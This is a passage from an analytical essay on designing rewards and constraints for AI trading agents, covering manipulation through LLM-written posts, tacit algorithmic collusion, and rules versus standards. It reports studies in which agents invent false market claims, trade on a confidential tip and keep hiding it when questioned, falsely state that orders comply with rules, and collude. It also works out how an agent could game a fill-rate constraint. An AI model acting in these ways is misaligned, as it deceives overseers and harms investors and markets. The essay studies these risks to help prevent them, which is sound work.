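A firm can calculate $H$ from its own records, although it may have to combine accounts from several countries. It can't calculate $\Delta B$ as reliably, because it doesn't know how other traders would have behaved without its orders. With anonymous order data, it can't tell whether ten later purchases came from ten people or from one algorithm reacting to the firm's trades.

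Jane Street has asked SEBI for order logs that identify its counterparties, with times, prices and quantities. SEBI removed the names because it doesn't allege that any counterparty colluded with the firm. Even with the names, the logs wouldn't show what those traders would have done if Jane Street had stayed out of the market.

A firm also does not know other parties' exposure to a benchmark. To estimate the harm from distorting it, the firm would need to know every contract that depends on it, including private contracts between banks. It would also need to know other firms' positions to tell whether anyone else stood to gain from pushing the price the same way. Two firms could each stay below a sensible limit while together moving the benchmark twice as much as either would alone.

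Other firms' algorithms are just as hard to observe. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that regulators can't study each learning algorithm in isolation, because each adapts to a market made up partly of the others. A developer can imitate those algorithms in a simulator, but the estimate of $\Delta B$ will be only as accurate as the imitations.

An exchange can match orders to accounts on its own market, but it usually can't see contracts traded elsewhere. A regulator can demand records of both from firms in its own country, but has to ask foreign regulators for the rest. So only the firm that trains the agent can check its own exposure before every order. Checking the firm's estimate of its effect on the benchmark requires data from more of the market, which only regulators can collect.

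## Manipulation through statements by agents that use language models

An agent that can publish text can move a price without placing an order. Information-based manipulation works through statements, such as a false rumour, a misleading research note or a message to a group of investors, rather than through the orders and trades used in trade-based manipulation.

Suppose the agent in the worked example buys its 1,000 shares at 100.00 but, instead of posting decoys, publishes a false claim that a larger company is about to make a takeover offer. Other traders raise the best bid to 100.04, and the agent sells and makes the same 40 dollars. Its order log contains one purchase, one sale and no cancellations, so a cancellation charge is zero, and its order-to-trade ratio is 2/2 − 1 = 0. A detector trained on order sequences has only two ordinary orders to score. Even the measure of price distortion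 fails if the designer's simulator removes the agent's orders but leaves the claim in place, because the bid then rises to 100.04 in both runs.

### An agent that learned to post

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a learning agent would use posts in this way. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell, and the agent could hold or owe at most 1,000 shares. The second, between −1 and 1, set the sentiment of a social media post. A program converted this number into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them, with a list of recent orders, to a small Llama 3.2 language model, which wrote the post. The reward was the percentage change in the agent's portfolio value since its last action, with no term for the posts.

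The intended victim was a trader that read a random sample of recent posts about once a minute. A separate language model labelled each post negative, neutral or positive and gave a confidence score. The trader added up the scores for each label and bet that the price would move in the direction of the label with the highest total. Llama also wrote the other posts in the trader's feed, basing them on historical orders.

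Both traders operated among replayed Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund on five days. Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could only trade and 180 in which it also posted. Averaged over the nine symbols, the results in dollars were:

| | Agent only trades | Agent also posts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | +533 | +803 |
| Trader that reads the posts | −17 | −20 |

The agent's average profit rose by half. It rose for seven of the nine symbols and fell for Alphabet and Palantir. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to choose sentiments that pushed the other trader into trades that helped the agent.

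That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Results varied so much between trials that the difference of 270 dollars is only about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming the trials were independent and evenly spread over the symbols. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The reader lost only 2 dollars more, so nearly all the extra profit came from the replayed orders, whose owners could not read the posts. Byrd also does not report how often the agent praised shares it held. A control in which the agent's posts had random sentiments would have helped.

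The setting also favoured manipulation. The victim followed a fixed rule and could not learn to ignore the feed, and the agent was tested on the same periods it had trained on. Larger language models might write more persuasive posts than the small ones in the experiment, but real investors have other sources of news.

A post by the agent falsely claimed that someone had sold 10,000 Apple shares within minutes. The trading network had chosen only a number. The language model invented the sale, and its prompt contained nothing about the agent's holdings. The false statement therefore came from a different component than the motive, which matters for assigning responsibility. A developer who inspects only one of the two components could miss the scheme.

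### Writers and readers of false statements

Newer evidence suggests that real language-model traders can be as easy to fool as Byrd's constructed victim. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position in a stock and showed them a fake headline. All three sold the whole position. They did the same after reading the false press release that erased 2.2 billion dollars of Emulex's market value in 16 minutes in 2000. When 400 agents that behaved this way traded in a simulated market, a single headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes.

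Those controls protect agents that read false news but do not restrain agents that write it, and the evidence on agents that write it is weaker. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which most traders followed fixed rules and some agents were assigned to run a pump and dump through messages. The experiment measures the damage manipulators can do, not whether an agent would choose to manipulate. In a market of 100 traders, about five manipulators were enough for an even chance of severe disruption. In a market of 2,000, it took about 44, a smaller share.

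Doubling the average number of connections between traders lowered the share of manipulators needed by 1.7 percentage points. Making traders more inclined to follow what they read had almost no effect. These results modestly support limiting how many people an agent's posts can reach.

An agent that uses a language model can also be persuaded to manipulate a market. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) put Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, in the role of a Deutsche Bank silver trader, using chats from a real lawsuit. A trader at another bank repeatedly asked it to help push the price. With neutral wording, the agent traded in the requested direction after 5 per cent of 60 requests. This rose to 33 per cent when the messages also warned of losses and made the agent responsible for avoiding them. Clients whose stop-loss orders were triggered by the price moves lost 2.81 million dollars,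 up from 0.76 million with neutral wording. The study scores trades by their direction, so the agent may have made some of them for other reasons. Still, a developer who tests an agent only on market data would not see this behaviour.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found that some language models produce price bubbles in a simulated market where participants can't communicate. A price rise after an agent's post is therefore weak evidence that the post caused it.

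### What a penalty on statements has to measure

A penalty for misleading statements needs to know whether a statement is false or misleading, whether it is material (important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision), and how far it moves the price. A simple version is

$$r' = r - \lambda\, F M \max(0,\; h\,\Delta P),$$

where $F$ is the estimated probability that the statement is false or misleading, $M$ is 1 if it is material and 0 if not, $h$ is the number of shares the agent holds, and $\Delta P$ is the price change that the statement causes.

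With 1,000 shares and a rise of 5 cents, the last factor is 50 dollars. Publishing the takeover rumour is then worth $40 - 50\lambda F$ dollars, compared with −10 dollars for selling at once, so the penalty makes publishing the worse choice only if $\lambda F$ exceeds 1. If a fact-checking model scores the rumour as certainly false ($F = 1$), a weight just above 1 is enough. But if the agent instead writes that "people are starting to talk about a bid", and this lowers $F$ to 0.2, the weight has to exceed 5. At a weight of 5, an honest agent is penalised 25 dollars for a true statement that the checker wrongly scores at 0.1, if the statement has the same effect on the price.

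The formula also misses an agent that spreads bad news before it buys, because $h$ is zero when the news spreads. To catch this, the designer would have to count the shares that the agent trades afterwards.

Truth is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because much writing about shares consists of opinions and forecasts. "This company will dominate its market" is neither true nor false when it is published, and a shareholder who sincerely believes it may be free to say so. But the EU's Market Abuse Regulation treats voicing an opinion in the media as manipulation if the speaker already holds a position, profits from the opinion's effect on the price, and has not properly disclosed the conflict of interest at the same time. Whether a statement is lawful can therefore depend on the speaker's position and disclosures.

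A text filter checks only what an agent writes, not its trading position. Suppose a company has reported five encouraging figures and five worrying ones. An agent that owns the shares can post only the encouraging figures, while an agent that has sold them short can post only the worrying ones, and every sentence will pass a fact check. Writing style doesn't reveal the manipulation either. To train a detector, *Hide-and-Shill* (2025) used a language model to write 5,000 "stealth manipulation" posts that closely resemble legitimate financial analysis.

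A more promising check is whether the agent's position changes its opinion. The designer can present the same evidence $e$ several times while varying only the holding $h$, and penalise the difference in sentiment,

$$\left| s(e,h) - s(e,0) \right|.$$

A sincere analyst buys because of an opinion, so the opinion should stay the same if the analyst's holdings change but the evidence does not. Byrd's agent would be well suited to a test of this, since its holdings are an input and its sentiment is a single number. An agent could still pass the test by publishing a negative opinion while it holds nothing and buying afterwards, so the designer should also forbid trading for some time after each post.

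Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a similar comparison for false reports. If a model prefers to deny a trade it made, but does not prefer to admit a trade it never made, the advantage of misleading someone probably contributes to the denial. Shkolnikov warns that a misleading statement alone does not establish this, because it might come from random word choice or from a role given in the prompt. The cause of the statement matters when a court considers intent, but it matters less to the developer, who has to prevent such statements in either case.

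### Separating the trader from the writer

The simplest hard constraint is to give the trading agent no way to publish statements. This doesn't interfere with the work of an agent that only executes orders. But the constraint has to cover private messages as well as public posts, which makes it impractical for an agent that negotiates with clients or other banks.

A firm that trades and publishes research could use a separate model for each. Byrd's language model had no access to the agent's holdings, but the sentiment setting still made the text serve the agent's interest. The trading agent must therefore have no control over the topic, tone or timing of the writing model's output, and the writing model's reward must also exclude trading profit.

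Merely dividing the work among several models may make misconduct more likely. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models a confidential tip about a merger. Single agents traded on it in 35.4 per cent of runs. Teams of three, with separate roles for information, strategy and the final decision, did so in 68.2 per cent. But these teams shared and discussed the tip, so the study did not test whether a barrier that keeps information apart would help.

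A program can easily disclose the firm's current position in every post, and a designer can make this a hard constraint. The disclosure would help a careful human reader, but Byrd's sentiment trader would have ignored it, and it would not make a false statement true. The position can also be hard to establish. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) describes cryptocurrency investment agents with pseudonymous operators. Several of these agents raised their money by launching their own tokens. Listing an agent's holdings would leave out whatever its operator owns.

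Another model could review each post before publication, with access to the firm's orders and positions. Results in *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the reviewing model should not see the writer's justification. In that study, models judged whether orders obeyed a simulated market's rules. Anthropic's Claude Fable wrongly approved 6 per cent of the forbidden orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the account, and 15 per cent when it also saw the trader's explanation. Explicitly instructing it to check each rule reduced that to 2 per cent. The other three models showed no clear effect of this kind.

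Recognising a pump and dump was harder. On a scale where 100 means no missed cases and no false alarms, Claude Fable scored 45.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 36.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 71.4. A simple statistical model trained on 900 labelled examples scored 76.8. These tests used trading records without posts, so a reviewer that also had the posts might do better.

### Instructions in plain language

A developer can also put the prohibition in the prompt, for example "do not publish misleading statements about shares you hold". Unlike a formula or a list of patterns, such an instruction can cover schemes that nobody anticipated, but it works only if the model follows it even when breaking it would be profitable.

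Luo and colleagues tested obedience to much clearer rules in September 2026. Models traded in simulated markets with rules such as a daily price limit and a ban on reselling shares bought the same day, and a program rejected any order that broke them. The prompts described the trader as either conservative or aggressive. The figures are percentages of submitted orders:

| Model | Broke a trading rule | Rejected for any reason, conservative | Rejected for any reason, aggressive |
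|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.0 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| Claude Fable | 11.5 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 28.8 |

All three models also had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit than when given a neutral instruction. The price paths differed between these conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive. GPT-6 Astra's low figures partly reflect inactivity, since it submitted no orders in about 42 per cent of sessions. Some breaches were accidental, because the standard prompt left out facts the model needed, such as how many shares it had bought that day.

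Models sometimes break rules even when they have the relevant facts. An older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, noted that a price had risen 15.4 per cent, past the 10 per cent limit. It tried to sell at that price anyway and wrote that the order complied with every rule. A ban on misleading statements is far vaguer than a price limit, so models may break it more often. But their developers have probably trained them harder against fraud than against breaches of a price limit.

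Pressure can largely cancel an ethical instruction. In the merger experiment, Onyame and colleagues told some teams to behave ethically but also told them that the firm's survival was at stake. In 80 per cent of runs, these teams traded on the tip, hid the reason and kept hiding it when questioned directly. That rate was 71 percentage points higher than for single agents. Further training on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, reduced the teams' rate to 3 per cent. Training worked far better than the instruction in this experiment, but the models were older open-weight ones, so the size of the problem may differ in current systems.

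Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. The share of cases in which they broke ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 0 to 62.8 per cent, depending on the model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to deceive when it has an incentive is distinct from its ability to deceive on request. A developer therefore has to test the particular model with the incentive it will face in use.

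A language model that follows its instructions may stop doing so if its developer then trains it on commercial results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers and audiences. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. If a language model writes about shares, its developer should therefore never train it on the profit from trading them, and a program outside the model should enforce the ban on trading after each post.

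## Tacit collusion, which no single agent's reward records

In tacit collusion, traders or algorithms sustain less competitive prices without any agreement. Two trading agents can do this without exchanging a message, posting a decoy order or publishing a false statement. Market makers can do it by quoting wider spreads than they need to cover their costs. Traders who know that a share is underpriced can do it by buying less than they would if they competed, which keeps the price low and leaves more profit for all of them.

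Suppose two agents choose in every round whether to compete or hold back. The table shows their profits in dollars, with the first agent's profit first.

| | Second agent competes | Second agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First agent competes | 2, 2 | 7, 1 |
| First agent holds back | 1, 7 | 5, 5 |

In a single round, competing pays more whatever the other agent does. In repeated rounds, holding back can pay if each agent responds to competition by competing from then on. With a discount factor $\gamma$, an agent does better to keep holding back if

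$$\frac{5}{1-\gamma} \geq 7 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is true when $\gamma$ is at least 0.4.

An agent's own profit doesn't show whether it is colluding. It might earn 5 dollars a round because both agents hold back, or because it competes and has better information than its rival. Their combined profit is more informative because it is 10 dollars when both hold back and 4 when both compete. A researcher can also force one agent to compete for a round and watch the other. If the other agent starts competing too, the threat of that response is probably why both were holding back. If it doesn't react, the first agent could have earned 7 dollars a round by competing but hadn't learned to.

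### Why each agent's orders look innocent

Every order in such a market can be genuine. The agent places each one to be filled and may have no other position that benefits from the price. It is also lawful for an agent to buy less than it could.

Some of the penalties designed to prevent manipulation can even encourage collusion. The market model in Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, helps to show why. Let $d$ be the gap between an asset's true value and its price before informed traders buy, and let $\theta$ be the price rise for each unit bought. If two informed agents buy $x_1$ and $x_2$ units, agent $i$ expects a profit of

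$$x_i\,\big(d - \theta(x_1 + x_2)\big).$$

If $\theta$ is the same in both cases, the results are:

| | Units each agent buys | Part of the gap that the price closes | Profit of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $d/3\theta$ | Two thirds | $d^2/9\theta$ |
| Both hold back as a cartel would | $d/4\theta$ | Half | $d^2/8\theta$ |

Holding back raises each agent's profit by 12.5 per cent and makes the price less accurate. But each agent's purchases now move the price by a quarter of the gap instead of a third, so a measure of distortion that removes one agent's orders at a time would show an improvement.

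An impact penalty is worse. If the designer subtracts $\lambda x_i^2$ from each agent's reward, competing agents each buy $d/(3\theta + 2\lambda)$ units. At $\lambda = \theta/2$, they buy the same quantity as a cartel, although neither agent has learned to collude.

### Informed traders that learn to hold back

Dou and colleagues tested whether agents would learn to hold back without such a penalty. Two Q-learning agents traded a new asset in each round. Each agent knew the asset's true value and the previous round's value and price, but never saw the other agent's orders. The market also included traders who bought and sold at random, investors who responded only to the price, and a market maker that set prices using past data. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each market, stopping each one only when the agents' strategies had not changed for a million rounds, which took between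 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

They measured collusion by

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\pi$ is the agents' average profit, $\pi_N$ the profit if they compete and $\pi_M$ the profit in a perfect cartel. When there was little random trading and plenty of investors who ignored information, $\Delta$ was about 0.75 and profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level.

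In that market, the agents had learned to punish each other. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more heavily for a round, it gained at the other's expense, and the price moved further than normal. Both agents responded to that price by trading heavily in the next round, and both earned less than usual. A random order equal to 0.25 per cent of an agent's usual order caused no reaction, but orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all led to similar bursts of heavy trading. When Dou and colleagues stopped the agents from observing the previous price, $\Delta$ fell to zero.

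The agents reached this result without reasoning about each other. Early in training they acted mostly at random, and heavy trading looked profitable. As random exploration faded, both traded heavily, and their estimates of what heavy trading earned fell. Eventually, holding back looked better after rounds when the price had moved only moderately. When both agents held back, the price again moved moderately, so they kept holding back. After a large price move, heavy trading still looked better, so they traded heavily, and this served as the punishment.

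With a lot of random trading, the agents could infer little from the previous price about what the other had done, and they did not learn to punish. They colluded anyway, because of a bias in learning. If random traders buy at the same time as an agent that is buying heavily, the price jumps and the agent makes a large loss. It then gives heavy buying a low Q-value and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result makes the Q-value too high, but the agent then repeats the action, which corrects the estimate. Over time, the agent abandons heavy trading more often than it should. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more heavily in this market, it earned more for that round and the other did not react.

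Collusion also weakened as they increased the number of agents from two to nine, although in the market with little random trading the decline began only at four agents. More collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid under both mechanisms.

The main doubt is whether agents would have time to learn this in a real market, where conditions don't stay the same for 20 million rounds. Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train agents in simulators before using them, so an agent could learn to hold back before it starts trading on an exchange.

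### Market makers that stop undercutting each other

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) simulates two Q-learning market makers that each quote a price to one customer at a time. The customer buys a share if the better price is low enough, then the asset pays off and the next customer arrives. The results are averages over 1,000 simulations of a million customers each. The market makers cannot use strategies based on punishment in this design, yet they usually settled on the same price, well above the competitive one.

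They did so because their feedback about undercutting was noisy. Suppose two market makers each offer 1,000 shares at 2 cents above their expected value and split the customers equally, so each earns an average of 10 dollars per customer. One that undercuts by half a cent wins every customer and earns an average of 15 dollars. But if the shares' value typically moves by 50 cents before the market maker learns its profit, a single sale can easily gain or lose 500 dollars. The market maker would need about 40,000 sales to bring the standard error of its average profit down to 2.50 dollars, half the advantage of undercutting, and it may have stopped experimenting by then.

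Prices were closer to the competitive level when there were more market makers or when agents experimented for longer. However, Colliard and colleagues found that firms had little reason to make their agents experiment longer. An agent that did so earned more at first by undercutting its rival, but the rival eventually cut its price too, and both firms were worse off. A developer who chooses the most profitable training settings could therefore keep prices high without intending to collude.

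### How well the result holds up

This research began with product pricing. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing firms. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the programs learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level by punishing deviations.

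Newer algorithms can learn to collude much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, uses soft actor-critic, a deep-learning method that can choose any price instead of picking from a list. Two such programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of simulations, the punishments they learned made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the rest, an agent could still have gained by deviating, so high prices alone don't prove that the agents have learned an effective threat.

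Deep learning has produced similar results in market making. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a study by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers settled on spreads above the competitive benchmark. But in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), an agent trained against a rival took much of the rival's business and narrowed the average spread. The setting was zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain was the other's loss, so the two had nothing to gain by colluding.

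*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning bidders in electricity markets could also sustain prices above the competitive level, particularly when the network limited how much power could flow. The study describes its results as an alarm bell rather than conclusive proof.

Critics doubt that this shows clever coordination. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reported that some Q-learning results did not hold when noise was added, and suggested that better exploration might make collusion harder. PYMNTS's *Algorithmic Collusion or Algorithmic Confusion?* similarly argues that high prices often come from limitations in an algorithm's design, and that more sophisticated algorithms often compete more effectively. This explanation fits the learning bias well but is less convincing for agents that retaliate, and customers pay the higher price in either case.

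More capable agents may find other ways to coordinate. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) gave simulated traders a planning module. When enough other investors chased rising or falling prices, the traders learned to create bubbles together and then sell to those investors, again without communicating. This resembles a pump and dump by several traders, though they never agreed to carry one out.

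Collusion between language-model agents may also continue after the reward for it has ended. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work but received more reward for approving it. Many pairs kept approving unverified work after being told that the reward had stopped, and a penalty on their payoffs had no significant effect. Wiping their memory ended the collusion every time. Checking work is very different from trading, so this result only suggests that a penalty may fail once collusion has formed.

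### The law on collusion without agreement

Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* explains that competition law has historically required an agreement or a concerted practice between competitors. An agreement was easy to establish against two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon's British site in 2016, who had agreed not to undercut each other, programmed their software accordingly, and emailed each other when it malfunctioned. Two agents that independently learn to compete less aggressively leave no such evidence.

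Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies to collusion in financial markets, but Dou and colleagues argue that enforcement focuses on communication or shared intent, so it largely does not reach learned collusion. Market abuse law also fits poorly, because the agents' orders are genuine and give no false impression of willingness to trade. A regulator might argue that a persistently wide spread is an abnormal price under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, but it would have to explain which agent secured that price, since neither could have done so alone.

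In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that competition law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, especially those that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Courts look for communication between people because nobody can inspect the strategy in a person's head, but an investigator can run a program with different rival prices and see how it responds.

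This would work much better for agents that punish deviations, but it would miss those that hold back because of a learning bias. It could also catch a firm that cuts its price after a rival does, simply to keep its customers.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how it can exist without an agreement, or how there can be wrongdoing without intent. The objection is reasonable when applied to punishing past conduct under present law, but weaker against a new rule that tells developers in advance which properties to avoid. Firms may still be liable before such a rule exists. The lawyers Prompers, Ford and Plötz, in *Agentic AI*, warn that a company can't escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision, and expect regulators to ask whether the company could have predicted or prevented the result.

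### A penalty on wide spreads

The simplest term a designer could add is a penalty on the market maker's spread, but an honest market maker needs a wider spread when its customers may know more than it does. Colliard and colleagues found that their agents quoted wider spreads in such markets but charged a smaller markup over the competitive price.

Suppose the competitive selling price is 3 cents above a share's expected value in a risky market and 0.5 cents above it in a calm one. If the agents instead quote 3.5 and 1.5 cents above expected value, a charge on those full amounts falls more heavily on the risky market, even though the markup over the competitive price is only 0.5 cents there and 1 cent in the calm market. The charge also does nothing about informed traders that hold back their trading, because they may not quote a spread at all.

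### A penalty on reacting to rivals

The designer could instead stop the agent from responding to what its rivals did. In the market with little random trading, hiding the previous price eliminated collusion. But most trading agents need past prices to estimate risk or notice news. Dou and colleagues also warn that restricting memory can strengthen the learning bias. The market makers in Colliard and colleagues' study overcharged even without a strategy for punishing rivals.

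A penalty on retaliation alone is hard to define, because the retaliating agent is also protecting itself. In the two-agent example, if the rival keeps competing, an agent that competes too earns 2 dollars instead of 1. If the rival is holding back again, competing earns 7 dollars instead of 5. Retaliating therefore earns more that round in either case, and an honest competitor would do the same.

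### A penalty on profit above a competitive benchmark

If the competitive profit is 2 dollars, the designer could use the reward

$$r' = r - \lambda \max(0,\; r - 2).$$

The agent's rewards in the four situations are then:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Both compete | Both hold back | Competes while the other holds back | Holds back while the other competes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
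| 0.5 | 2 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |

A weight of 0.5 doesn't change the agents' incentives. A weight of 1 removes the extra reward for holding back together, but it also removes the extra reward for better research. A weight of 1.5 is counterproductive because the largest penalty falls on whichever agent breaks the collusion, so if one agent holds back, the other now does better by holding back too.

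Penalising the *combined* profit works better. Let $J$ be the two agents' total profit and let each agent receive

$$r_i' = r_i - \max\left(0,\; \frac{J - 4}{2}\right).$$

Each agent then gets 2 if both compete or both hold back. If only one competes, it gets 5 and the other gets −1. Competing is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, and the agents gain nothing by colluding.

The designer still has to estimate the competitive total, which is another counterfactual. If the estimate is 8 dollars instead of 4, holding back together is worth 4 dollars to each agent and competing together is worth 2, so the incentive to collude returns. The designer also needs both agents' profits, which a firm has when it trains both agents in a simulator but not when its agent trades against another firm's. Exchanging profit figures with a competitor to calculate the penalty could look like the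 communication that competition authorities search for.

### Testing agents together

The developer can at least test for collusion in a simulator before the agent goes live. They can compare the agents' combined profit with the competitive level, then force one agent to compete and record how the others respond. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) uses forced price rises as well as cuts. Its learning program lowered its price after a rival's cut and generally raised it after an increase.

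The developer can also test for collusion by replacing one agent with another that was trained separately. According to Cahyono, Q-learning pricing agents stop colluding when they meet a new rival. If combined profit falls sharply after the swap, the original pair had probably learned to depend on each other's restraint. If it stays high, the developer still can't rule out collusion, because agents trained on similar data may share the same learning bias.

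## What to fix as rules and what to leave to later judgement

It is often easier to judge after the event than in advance whether a wide spread was justified or a cancelled order was honest. Legal theorists call a command a rule if its content is settled before anyone acts, and a standard if a judge settles its content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

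Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules take more effort to create, because someone has to work out the right answer for cases that may never happen. Standards take more effort to use, because people have to guess what a judge will decide and the judge has to work out each case. Rules therefore usually take less effort overall when conduct is frequent, and standards when it is rare or varied. Kaplow treats the choice between deciding before or after the conduct as separate from how detailed the law should be, since a rule can be crude or elaborate.

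If a rule costs $F$ to write and test, and judging a case under a standard costs $c$ more than applying the rule, the rule is cheaper for more than $F/c$ cases. Suppose a rule against spoofing costs 50,000 dollars and a human reviewer costs 20 dollars more per episode than applying the rule. The rule is cheaper after 2,500 episodes, and an agent may train on a million. But if a language model could do the same review for one cent more per episode than the rule, the threshold would be five million episodes.

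### A rule that depends on intent

Market abuse law combines fixed rules with later judgement, as in the EU, where a general prohibition comes with a list of specific examples. American futures law has no complete definition of manipulation, and one explanation quoted by Abrantes-Metz and colleagues is that the concept is "constantly evolving". Fox and colleagues write that when securities law is vague in this way, similar cases end differently, and enforcement misses some harmful trades while deterring some useful ones.

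The American ban on spoofing defines the offence in one short phrase, which makes it look more like a rule, but the definition depends on whether the trader intended to cancel the order. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, traders complained that the wording could cover many kinds of legitimate trading. Michael Coscia, who had commissioned the decoy programs, argued on appeal that the ban was unconstitutionally vague. A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

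Coscia argued that the law did not give traders fair notice of what "spoofing" meant. He said Congress had put the word in quotation marks because it wrongly believed that the industry had an agreed definition. The CFTC had not issued a rule defining the term either. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, wrote for the court that the words in brackets after the term were the definition, so traders needed no other source.

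On enforcement, Coscia said that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders and that no "tangible parameters" separated him from the rest. The court replied that his conduct fell so clearly within the ban that he could not rely on the doubts of a hypothetical honest trader. It added that prosecutors can charge people only if they believe a jury will find that those people intended to cancel their orders when they placed them. The reference to intent therefore helped the ban survive his challenge, although it also makes the ban hard to write as a formula.

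The court did use numbers as evidence of that intent. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders filled, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent for other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade, while the ratio for other traders was between 0.9 and 2.6. Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that a jury could infer it from the evidence as a whole.

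### Why exact rules invite evasion

A designer could turn one of these figures into a constraint, for example by requiring at least 10 per cent of the agent's large orders to fill. The figures were good evidence against Coscia partly because he had not been trying to keep them normal. An agent trained under the constraint would try to keep its figure normal, so that figure would be weaker evidence of whether it was manipulating the market.

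Suppose the agent in the worked example runs its scheme nine times, posting 45 decoys and making 360 dollars. It then places five more buy orders for 2,000 shares at the best ask, which fill at once, and sells the shares at the best bid. Each of these round trips loses 20 dollars. Five of its 50 large orders have now filled, so it satisfies the constraint and keeps 260 dollars.

People exploit exact rules too. In *Upton v. SEC* (1996), which Ripple discusses, the defendant had complied with the letter of an SEC rule but, in the agency's view, violated its purpose. The SEC knew that firms were doing this but did not properly warn the public until after he had stopped. The court held that he had not had reasonable notice. The traditional argument for vague standards is that they give people no exact boundary to work up to.

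A trained agent has no right to fair notice, so its developer may penalise conduct that no earlier version of the specification mentioned. But the agent can learn to avoid that conduct only if it is penalised often enough, and courts act much too slowly and rarely for that. Coscia's scheme began in August 2011, and a jury convicted him more than four years later. Fox and colleagues count 229 SEC enforcement actions for market manipulation over five years, whereas a developer can use a reward term to score an agent's conduct millions of times in one training run.

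### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with a contract. A complete contract would state the reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) also uses the comparison and adds that contracts written to be complete become complex and strange. Parties leave some contracts incomplete on purpose because they expect a court with better information to fill the gaps later.

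Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, which knocks over a vase that appears in its path. A worker paid by the box walks around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention one, because she knows she could be charged for it, criticised or fired. Law and custom have added an implied term to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human aims will need similar support from outside the reward function. They don't propose building in a fixed list of norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

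They raise the objection themselves that a worker has interests of her own, whereas the designer chooses the agent's goal. They reply that a conflict arises anyway once the reward differs from what the designer wanted. A more serious difficulty for trading is that American courts have disagreed about whether genuine trades can be manipulative at all, whereas the worker can predict what a court would say about the vase. Even an agent that could look up the implied terms would find them disputed, and a Q-learner that observes only prices and its own orders can't look them up.

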